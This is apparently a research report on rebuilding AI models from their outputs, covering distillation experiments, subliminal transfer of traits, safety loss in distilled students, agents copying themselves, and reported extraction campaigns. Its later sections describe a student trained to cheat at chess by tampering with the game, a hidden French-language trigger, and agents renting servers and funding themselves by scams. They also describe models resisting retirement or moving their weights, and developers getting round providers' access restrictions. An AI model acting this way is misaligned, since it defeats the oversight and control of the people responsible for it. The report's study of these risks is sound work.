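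| 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat version, the starting point for s1 | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| s1, after 1,000 solutions from Gemini | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| R1's student, after 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The AIME has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than 3 points. Small differences therefore mean little, but the larger ones are hard to dismiss. The last row comes from DeepSeek, which ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a Qwen base model. The result scored 25 points below the model trained on R1's outputs.

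R1's student had 800 times as many examples as s1, but the number of examples may not explain its lead. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 of their questions, the AIME score rose only from 50.0% to 53.3%. The teachers also differed in ability, with Gemini scoring 60.0% on the AIME and R1 79.8%. s1 improved even though an automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of its 1,000 training solutions, which suggests that it was learning how to work through a problem.

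Both sides of the dispute explain their results similarly. Muennighoff and colleagues suppose that the Qwen model's trillions of tokens of pretraining already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. Gudibande and colleagues also regarded pretraining as the main source of a model's abilities and expected imitation to work very well on a powerful base model. Their LLaMA models were weak, so imitation had little ability to activate, whereas the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could solve a quarter of the AIME problems before training on any of the examples.

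The lessons also differed in content. A short answer to a factual question, such as who sang a song, teaches one fact that does not help with the next question. A long worked solution shows how to divide up a problem, check a step and abandon an approach that is not working, and a student that already knows the mathematics can apply these habits to other problems. The 2025 datasets also concentrated on the subjects that the tests covered, so they were closer to the successful targeted experiment of 2023 than to the unsuccessful broad one.

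The R1 students are no longer close to the best models. *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*, an entry in the research organization Epoch AI's list of models, reports a score of 64% on GPQA Diamond for the 32-billion-parameter student. The best score is now 96%. DeepSeek had cautioned that progress beyond existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### What reasoning traces add, and what they cost

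The comparison between 2023 and 2025 changes the base model, the teacher and the training data at once. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the training data by using a single teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. The teacher answered the same questions in both modes, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on either the plain answers or the answers with their reasoning traces.

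Students trained on traces usually outscored students of the same size trained on plain answers, and larger students gained more from traces. After training on 1.3 million general-purpose examples, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 53.6% on open-ended mathematics with plain answers and 74.7% with traces. The teacher scored 92.1%. The half-billion-parameter student scored 17.7% with plain answers and 22.4% with traces. When all the training examples were mathematical, traces lowered the smallest student's score from 14.5% to 9.2%. Traces and a capable base model therefore both contribute to a student's skill, and traces are of little use without such a base.

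Traces are also 5 to 20 times as long as plain answers, so both training and use take more compute. Boizard and colleagues found that, for the same amount of compute, training a larger student on plain answers usually worked better than training a smaller one on traces. On general multiple-choice questions, for example, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces and took a fifth of the training compute. Traces were worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and in students with at least 7 billion parameters. Even then, training data in which 25% to 50% of the examples had traces gave most of the benefit.

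Someone rebuilding a model from saved outputs could therefore partly make up for missing traces by starting from a larger open-weight model. This stops working once the available hardware can't support a larger model.

### When the teacher is far ahead of the student

Busbridge and colleagues measured the capacity gap in students trained on a teacher's probabilities. Other researchers have reported that small students trained on a teacher's text also sometimes learn more from a weaker teacher than from a stronger one. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated some of these text experiments, training Qwen2.5 students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on solutions to competition mathematics problems. Unlike the earlier researchers, they also tested the students before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, whichever teacher it had.

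Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that the training overwrote abilities the students had acquired in pretraining. That seems hard to reconcile with s1, which used a student from the same model family. The choice of questions may explain the difference. For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues kept only questions that the student had failed before training. The earlier experiments kept only questions that both teachers being compared had solved, and in one comparison the weaker teacher had just 3 billion parameters. A student with 14 or 32 billion parameters would have learned little from such questions.

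For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were on average more than 30 percentage points ahead of the students, and let each teacher use every question it had answered correctly. Distillation now helped consistently on 10 or 11 tasks, depending on the pair of teachers. When the teachers had 14 and 72 billion parameters, the smallest students showed some sign of doing better with the smaller teacher on 8 of the 11 tasks. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning, a similar effect appeared on only 2 of 10. Where one teacher was much better at the task, its students did at least as well as the other teacher's students. The capacity gap is real, but in practice it is seldom a reason to avoid the better teacher. However, these teachers were far smaller than a frontier model, so the experiments do not cover the widest gaps.

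On-policy distillation has a related limitation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success. The student and the teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student did not encounter in its own training, not just a higher test score. In one experiment, teachers of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters from the same family were indistinguishable from the student's side.

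### A tenth of the cost of reinforcement learning

If both conditions hold, on-policy distillation can take far less compute than reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites results that Qwen3's developers reported for a student trained each way. The student scored 67.6% on the 2024 AIME after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), and 74.4% when trained instead with 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the result, matching reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute.

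The saving comes from how much the student learns from each attempt, not from using less compute per token. A reinforcement learning attempt of 10,000 tokens might yield a single verdict, right or wrong, while a teacher grades every one of those tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that a variant in which a model serves as its own teacher needs 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning. If the teacher is the same size as the student, each token takes 2 × N FLOP for the student to write, 2 × N for the teacher to grade and 6 × N for the student to learn from. The total of 10 × N is the same as for reinforcement learning in the accounting given earlier, and a larger teacher raises it.

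Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*) compared the teacher's grades with the change to the weights that would most improve the student's chance of success. The grades matched this change much more closely on failed attempts than on successful ones, where they were often just noise. The student may not have to finish its attempts, because the method doesn't need a final answer to reward. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, 2026) propose grading only the first part of each attempt, or starting with short attempts and lengthening them during training.

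Developers of large models quickly adopted on-policy distillation. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the makers of DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used the method to combine them into one model. The teachers in these projects are usually no larger than the student. They start from the same base model and differ only in their additional training.

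The one-tenth figure covers only passing on a skill that the teacher already has, not producing the teacher. It also assumes that the teacher is available throughout training to grade new attempts, so a model that exists only as saved outputs could not fill that role. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) relaxes this second requirement by training students on a compact record of the teacher's probabilities. It reports performance comparable to the standard method with 10.6 to 11.5 times fewer GPU hours. Someone would still have to make that record while the teacher was running, with access to its probabilities.

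### Good students that disagree with their teachers

A student can score well on tests without being a copy of its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how closely student image classifiers matched their teachers under conditions that should have been ideal. The student had the same architecture and number of weights as the teacher and learned from the teacher's full probabilities. The two agreed on over 99% of new images when a small network classified handwritten digits, but on only about 77% when a larger network classified CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories.

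The students did the task reasonably well, and in some tests they were more accurate than their teachers, which would be impossible for a perfect copy. Part of the agreement between students and teachers did not come from copying, because two good classifiers will agree on many images when both are right. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best student agreed with it 86% of the time, but students of a different teacher often agreed with it nearly as often.

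Stanton and colleagues found that more data and longer training raised the agreement between student and teacher only a little. Even on the images used in training, it rose only from 79% to 83% when they made 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300. The only change that produced a nearly perfect match was starting the student close to the teacher's finished weights, which a rebuilder would not have. A blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random numbers was close enough, but a blend with 25% teacher weights was not. Starting the student from the weights the teacher had before its training made no difference.

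Later work supports the distinction between skill and fidelity. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100%, although students with little training data gained more from distillation when they agreed more closely with the teacher. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relationship between students' scores and their agreement with the teacher. On two sets of mathematical word problems, students that agreed more with the teacher did worse.

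A chatbot picks its tokens at random, so even a perfect copy would not match its answers word for word. Gudibande and colleagues therefore compared two of ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt and found that they had 49% of their words in common. Their best imitator's answers had 42.5% in common with ChatGPT's. By that measure the imitation was quite close, but it still got facts wrong.

### The pretrained model underneath

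In the experiments with text, all the students were pretrained models. Gudibande et al. started from GPT-2 and LLaMA, DeepSeek from Qwen and Llama, and Muennighoff et al. and Boizard et al. from Qwen. The seven GPU hours used to train s1 were therefore only the last and smallest part of the compute that went into the model. On-policy distillation depends even more directly on a capable starting point, because the teacher grades text that the student writes, and grading gibberish is useless.

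Anyone who can download the same base model avoids the rest of that cost. The base model still limits the result, because fine-tuning brings out and redirects what it has already learned but adds relatively little knowledge. The further the best open-weight model is behind the lost model, the more the fine-tuning data would have to supply.

Busbridge and colleagues trained their student models from scratch, so distillation had to take the place of pretraining. A common rule for ordinary training is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute. A student with the example model's 50 billion active parameters would therefore train on a trillion tokens. At 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token for teacher and student together, the run would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4% of the original training compute. The student would probably be noticeably weaker than the original model, because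 the rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token and the original was trained on 30 times as much text.

Saving the teacher model's outputs in advance would also be awkward. At two bytes per logit and 130,000 logits per token, the outputs for a trillion tokens would fill about 260,000 terabytes. Keeping only the 20 most likely tokens at each position would reduce this to roughly 100 terabytes, still a hundred times the size of the weights.

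## Whether a rebuilt model would have the same goals and character

A student model that matches its teacher in mathematics may still refuse different requests, have different preferences and cheat more or less often. Goals are hard to measure directly, so researchers studying what else a student learns from its teacher's outputs look at simpler things, such as stated preferences and answers to harmful requests.

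### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a teacher can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves owls. They do this in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation.
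2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers and ask it for its favorite animal.

The student is never given the instruction about owls, but it names owls more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models with 10,000 number sequences per animal. In one set of students, wolves appeared in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9% for the original model, but there was no effect for dolphins.

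The wolf result depended on how the students were trained and prompted. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The effect faded if the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Without the standard system prompt they had seen in training, the same students mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers.

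Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that share a starting point with their teacher. Suppose both begin with the same weights, and the teacher's training then changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J × Δ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by

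student's change = η × Jᵀ × J × Δ

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this change by Δ shows whether the student moved in the teacher's direction. The result is η × |J × Δ|², which can't be negative. The step therefore never takes the student in the opposite direction, whatever the training text is about. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs is no longer J × Δ and the argument fails.

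The theorem gives the direction of the step but not how far the student moves toward the teacher, so it doesn't conflict with Nief and colleagues finding no effect when they trained all the weights. In practice, the effect also depends on the training algorithm. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that plain gradient descent, the kind of step in the theorem, did not pass on preferences in language models, while a common variant that rescales the step for each weight did.

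The experiments are consistent with the theorem about the starting point. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues explain this with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that change a model's behavior when added to its internal values. Telling the teacher that it loves cats has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector, and training the student on the numbers the teacher writes produces a similar vector in the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed on. Other models represent the same preference with different vectors, so the traces in the teacher's numbers have little effect on them.

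A favorite animal is not much like a goal, and Cloud and colleagues called the traits they tested simplistic, according to Nature Asia. Dubiński and colleagues tested more complex ones. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where it could win only by tampering with the game, then trained students on number sequences from that teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

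These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens as well as from text. In a third experiment, the teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text picked up part of this skill, but a student that saw only the text learned just the format of the answers. Text alone did improve a skill that the student already had in a weak form, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. The teacher scored 95.2%.

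A weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests can also pass to another model through harmless text. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a Qwen model's refusals until it complied with 92% of harmful requests instead of 4%. They then trained a fresh copy on the weakened model's answers to harmless questions. The copy complied with 60% of harmful requests, compared with 6% for a copy trained on the unweakened model's answers, so about 61% of the change had transferred. In the same experiment with a Llama model, at most 32% transferred.

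A model rebuilt on its own original base might therefore recover some traits that nobody tried to save. But an API model's base is normally as inaccessible as its finished weights. A model rebuilt on another company's base would probably lose any traits that only this channel transmits.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes one known way around the problem, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects from existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It keeps the pairs in which a system prompt describing the trait most increases the teacher's relative preference for the preferred answer. Training on those pairs strengthened the trait even in four models unrelated to the teacher. But someone would have to choose the traits and select the pairs while they still had access to the teacher's probabilities.

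### Refusals after distillation

Most of what a model does is visible in its text, and a student model can learn visible behavior whatever base model it starts from. The student should therefore learn to refuse as the original does if its training text contains enough refusals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, states in its *Issue Brief* (2026) on unauthorized distillation that models distilled for coding learn "little, if any" of their source models' safety training, but it gives no measurements.

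Three experiments tested how often models gave unsafe answers after being trained to imitate another model. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on 25,000 harmless answers from the medical model Meditron-7B, for about $12. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to pass on refusals deliberately, by training three open models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts from a safety test in ten languages. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones of the same family using ordinary, harmless instructions. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that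 drew an unsafe answer. The tests differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Student | Training material | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Harmless medical answers | 46% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 2B | o1-mini's responses | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | o1-mini's responses | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | o1-mini's responses | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary instructions | 16.0% | 51.4% |
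| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary instructions | 26.7% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary instructions | 36.3% | 41.0% |

Every student became less safe, although the change for Llama with o1-mini's responses was too small to be statistically significant. The students lost some of their own refusals as well as failing to learn their teachers'. The medical result is the most dramatic, but it is also the weakest evidence, because it rests on 50 prompts and the teacher gave unsafe answers to 66% of them. o1-mini gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time, and its students still became less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute part of the decline to responses that discuss a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. Removing those responses reduced the decline and reversed it in some students.

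Much of the loss of safety seems to come from fine-tuning in general. When Budathoki and colleagues trained Gemma on the dataset's own answers, without a teacher, its rate of unsafe answers rose to 53.2%, slightly higher than with a teacher. Formatting mattered more. Without the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, the distilled Gemma student gave unsafe answers to only 19.2% of the prompts.

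Other results are mixed. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared the six models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 with the models they started from. Four got worse at identifying risky content, but four, not the same four, gave harmful responses less often. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that a distilled model leaked private information in 49.7% of cases in one test, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model did so in 96.5%. However, the distilled model produced stereotypes about twice as often as the instruction-tuned one.

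A student model can learn safety from its teacher when the training aims at it. In *SafeSteer* (2026), students became safer by learning from a teacher steered so strongly toward refusal that it turned down nearly all harmless requests, but they did not learn to refuse so excessively. The choice of teacher matters, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students. Details of how a model refuses can also carry over to students built on different base models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in two students of R1, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, the first sentence of the reasoning sometimes determined whether the model would refuse.

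The Forum's statement therefore fairly describes what usually happens when someone collects answers to teach a skill, but not what distillation can do. *DART* (2026) suggests that distillation passes on explicit knowledge of a task but loses the implicit constraints on behavior. This may be because a collection of coding answers contains few requests that the teacher would have refused. Unless someone had saved examples of the old model's refusals, a rebuilt model would mostly keep the refusals of its new base model, in a weakened form.

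### Moving the files and borrowing a model

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent could avoid training altogether if the part worth keeping is its text files. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes, one twenty-millionth the size of the example model's weights, and anyone can download the rest of the harness. In the essay's harmless example, a user asks her agent to copy itself. The agent rents a server through her account, installs OpenClaw, transfers its files and starts a second agent with the same personality.

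The essay focuses on copies that no human supervises. These agents would need money for servers and model access, which they might get from small jobs or scams. They can also edit their own files, so versions that happened to spread better would become more common. Eggsyntax compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and considers it less serious than the harm from models copying their own weights. But it could come sooner because it requires much less skill.

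The agent is vulnerable because it doesn't carry its own model, so the provider of whatever model it calls can block it. Hosting companies can shut down its server, and payment services can cut off its money. In March 2026, eggsyntax thought that open-weight models were still poor at long tasks, so the first such agents would depend on a few commercial providers. But an agent can switch providers, and once an open-weight model is good enough, no single company can stop the agent.

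Several readers doubted that the danger was close. One, whose OpenClaw agent asked permission before doing almost anything, expected trouble only when open-weight models matched the then-leading models. The reader estimated this would take six to nine months. Another thought website checks against bots would stop most agents, and the failures would give people time to prepare. Eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%.

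Readers also disagreed about how to respond. One warned that partial suppression could leave behind the agents that are hardest to stop, much as an unfinished course of antibiotics leaves resistant bacteria. Some thought clumsy early replicators would be a useful warning to the public.

One reader objected to the word "personality", pointing out that a character usually comes from a prompt and weights together, so the files contain only part of it. Another added that Claude shows a fairly narrow range of characters whatever the prompt. Eggsyntax replied that the term was meant to refer to what the agent has to copy, which does not include the model.

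*Persona self-replication experiment* (April 2026) tested how well a character carries over from one model to another. The researchers took a prompt from Reddit for an "awakened" AI persona and fine-tuned GPT-4o until it favored that identity. With help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this model then specified what a successor should preserve and produced 50 conversations. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-4o and a Llama model on those conversations.

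They then removed the persona's prompt and asked each model to rate seven possible identities on a scale from −2 to +2. GPT-4o's rating of the persona, relative to the other six, rose from −1.08 to +1.38. Llama's rose only from +0.25 to +0.42.

In another test, the original persona was given two responses and had to pick its own. When the copies had the persona's prompt, it was right 58% of the time against the GPT-4o copy and 52% against the Llama copy. With 50 questions, neither result was distinguishable from guessing. When the GPT-4o copy lacked the prompt, the original was right 98% of the time, so the prompt supplied much of the recognizable character.

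The judge was not very reliable, however. It took responses from an ordinary GPT-4o that had the prompt but no extra training for its own 78% of the time. The researchers had also rewritten the judge's instructions because an earlier version favored exaggerated imitations. According to the same post, users who tried to move their GPT-4o companions to other models generally did not get a faithful copy.

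### What counts as the same model

On one view, a model is its weights, which gives a clear test because two files are either identical or not. By this test, a distilled student is a different model from its teacher, however similar they are, and an agent that moves its files and calls another company's model is now running on a different model. But strictly applied, the test also makes every small update a new model, even if no user could notice the difference, and it doesn't account for the changes of character within a single file that Loi described.

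On the other view, a model is a pattern of behavior, and any weights that produce the pattern count as that model. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) discusses a related proposal from Anthropic that the object of moral consideration is the Assistant persona, not the underlying network. A rebuilt model could then be the same model to some degree. Someone would have to decide how much similarity is enough and which behavior matters most, since a student model can keep its teacher's mathematical ability but lose the teacher's tendency to refuse certain requests. Similarity also does not determine how many individuals there are. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* argues that two systems can have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern.

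The two views also imply different behavior in a model that tried to preserve itself. *Persona self-replication experiment* suggests that a model that identified with its weights would try to prevent its retirement or move the weights file, while one that identified with its persona might try to get descriptions of that persona into the training data of future models.

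## Observed campaigns to extract models through their outputs

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that rival developers had secretly collected outputs from its models to train their own. These campaigns are the closest thing to a real test of whether a frontier model can be rebuilt from its outputs. Conditions were favorable, since the accused companies had data centers, research staff and capable base models, and the original models were still running while the companies collected outputs. A model trying to rebuild itself after losing its weights might have none of these advantages.

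### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that run large networks of accounts.

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax sought different capabilities from Claude. DeepSeek used over 150,000 exchanges to collect reasoning on many kinds of tasks. It also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide and write censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, held over 3.4 million exchanges on coding, data analysis, computer vision and tool use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. MiniMax held over 13 million exchanges, mostly on agentic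 coding. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI and Google made similar reports the same month. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI's complaint about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Google described a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models but did not name a culprit, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

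Lawfare reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, puts Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added. At the peak rate, Alibaba would have matched the number of exchanges in all three February campaigns combined in under six days. Alibaba's system had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and converted the transcripts into fine-tuning data. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) counts nearly 200 million exchanges across the five campaigns in Anthropic's account, so Alibaba was responsible for about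 three quarters of them.

Some outputs were collected from customers' ordinary use, without a dedicated campaign. Anthropic found that resellers often save the exchanges passing through their services and sell the transcripts without telling users. It also accuses Moonshot of giving some of its own customers Claude's answers instead of Kimi's and keeping the exchanges for training. Large collections of a frontier model's outputs therefore already exist outside its developer's control, and they would remain if the model were lost.

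In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation and called it the "core" of the companies' development strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

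### How firm the accusations are

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on September 9. It said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), which covered the June letter for the state newspaper *Global Times*, reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. It also quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who saw the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leaders.

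Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, request metadata, the timing of product launches and, in some cases, what other companies saw on their own services. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. This evidence is fairly specific, but only Anthropic can see the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI's public evidence against Moonshot is weaker. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign without offering hard evidence.

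Claims about which outputs went into which model are harder to accept, because some of the dates do not fit. The three agencies list the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these came out in August and September 2025, months after the first release of R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. Anthropic says that Alibaba's transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but models in the 3.5 and 3.6 series were available by April. The 151 million exchanges counted from May onward can't have contributed to those releases, so if Anthropic is right, Alibaba must have collected others earlier.

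The sharpest disagreement is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw no evidence of distillation and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The three agencies later wrote that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3, but gave no amount. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who works on open models, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case that involved its most advanced class of models, which is compatible with both views because Moonshot could have collected the data and still had little time to use it.

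### Four uses for another model's outputs

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model. Only two match the usual picture of a student model copying a teacher model's answers.

**Synthetic data.** The developer asks the stronger model to write new training material, such as scenarios, tasks and worked solutions. The tasks can be as useful as the answers, because reinforcement learning needs problems for the model to attempt. Anthropic writes that some operators wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose.

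A developer can train its model on a stronger model's **reasoning traces** as well as its answers. Many American companies hide their models' reasoning to prevent this. In one of its techniques, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. This reconstruction may not match how the model actually reached the answer, but a student model can still learn from it.

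In **data cleaning**, the stronger model sorts through the developer's existing training material and removes duplicates, junk and solutions with subtle mistakes. The student may never train on text the stronger model wrote, but it still benefits from that model's assessment of which material is useful.

**Grading.** The stronger model judges the student's attempts, and its verdicts are the reward in reinforcement learning. CNAS points out that it takes a capable grader to judge whether a large program has been correctly converted into another language, but not to check a sum. A grader that returns only text judges a whole attempt at once, so the student learns less from it than it would from on-policy distillation.

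The campaigns also included uses that fit none of these categories. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to build its training infrastructure and to research model architectures, and the three agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for its internal software. A company that uses a model for engineering work benefits even if none of the model's text ends up in the training data.

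### How much text the campaigns collected

The companies that reported the campaigns counted exchanges or requests, but training depends on tokens. CNAS cites an estimate by Lambert that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, CNAS uses an estimate by Epoch AI that the entire fine-tuning dataset for DeepSeek's R1 had 6.4 billion tokens. (In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from April, the 800,000 examples used to train R1's students come to only about 4 billion, because the author assumes shorter examples.)

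CNAS concludes that the extracted data would exceed R1's dataset by "orders of magnitude" even if split among the three companies. An equal share would be 8 to 21 times the size of that dataset, which is closer to one order of magnitude, and the actual shares were far from equal. The table applies Lambert's range to each company and adds the later figure for Alibaba.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at Lambert's rate | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning data |
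|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120–325 billion | 19–51 |
| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.4–3.8 trillion | 220–590 |

DeepSeek's exchanges would have filled only a fraction of such a dataset. Alibaba's would amount to about 5% to 13% of the example model's 30 trillion training tokens. Alibaba's figure is the least certain because its requests may have been longer or shorter than those in the February campaigns.

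These figures could also greatly overstate the amount of distinct text. In agentic work, the harness resends the earlier steps of a task to the model with every request, and a single task may take a hundred requests or more. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges might then cover only a million or so tasks. That would be about the usual size of a fine-tuning dataset, which Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts at around a million prompts.

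CNAS also argues that collecting data this way spares Chinese developers' scarce computing power, because the American company runs the model. The direct saving seems modest. If Claude were the size of the example model, processing 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens would take at most 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4% of the example model's training run. The developers save more by not having to develop a model that can write such answers.

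### How much the outputs helped

CNAS infers from the companies' behavior that distillation benefits them. It argues that they are well-funded, technically able firms in a fiercely competitive market, and that persisting with distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not help them. It adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and that China has relatively few companies selling the expert-written data and training tasks that American developers buy.

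That is a reasonable argument that the companies benefited, but it doesn't show by how much. A company only has to expect an exchange to be worth more than it costs, and these exchanges could be very cheap. Anthropic reports that the resellers' networks often ran on stolen payment cards and stolen API credentials. The shortage of expert data is stronger support for CNAS's argument, because it suggests that the companies had few good substitutes.

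Lambert accepts that distillation helps but thinks its role is shrinking. In his account, it matters most at the start of fine-tuning, when a developer wants to introduce a new way of reasoning or enter a field where American models are far ahead. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems. The developer collects some problems, gets a frontier model's solutions and trains on them. Much work remains after that, including generating and filtering more data and running extensive reinforcement learning. Distillation accounted for more of the final result when developers did less reinforcement learning.

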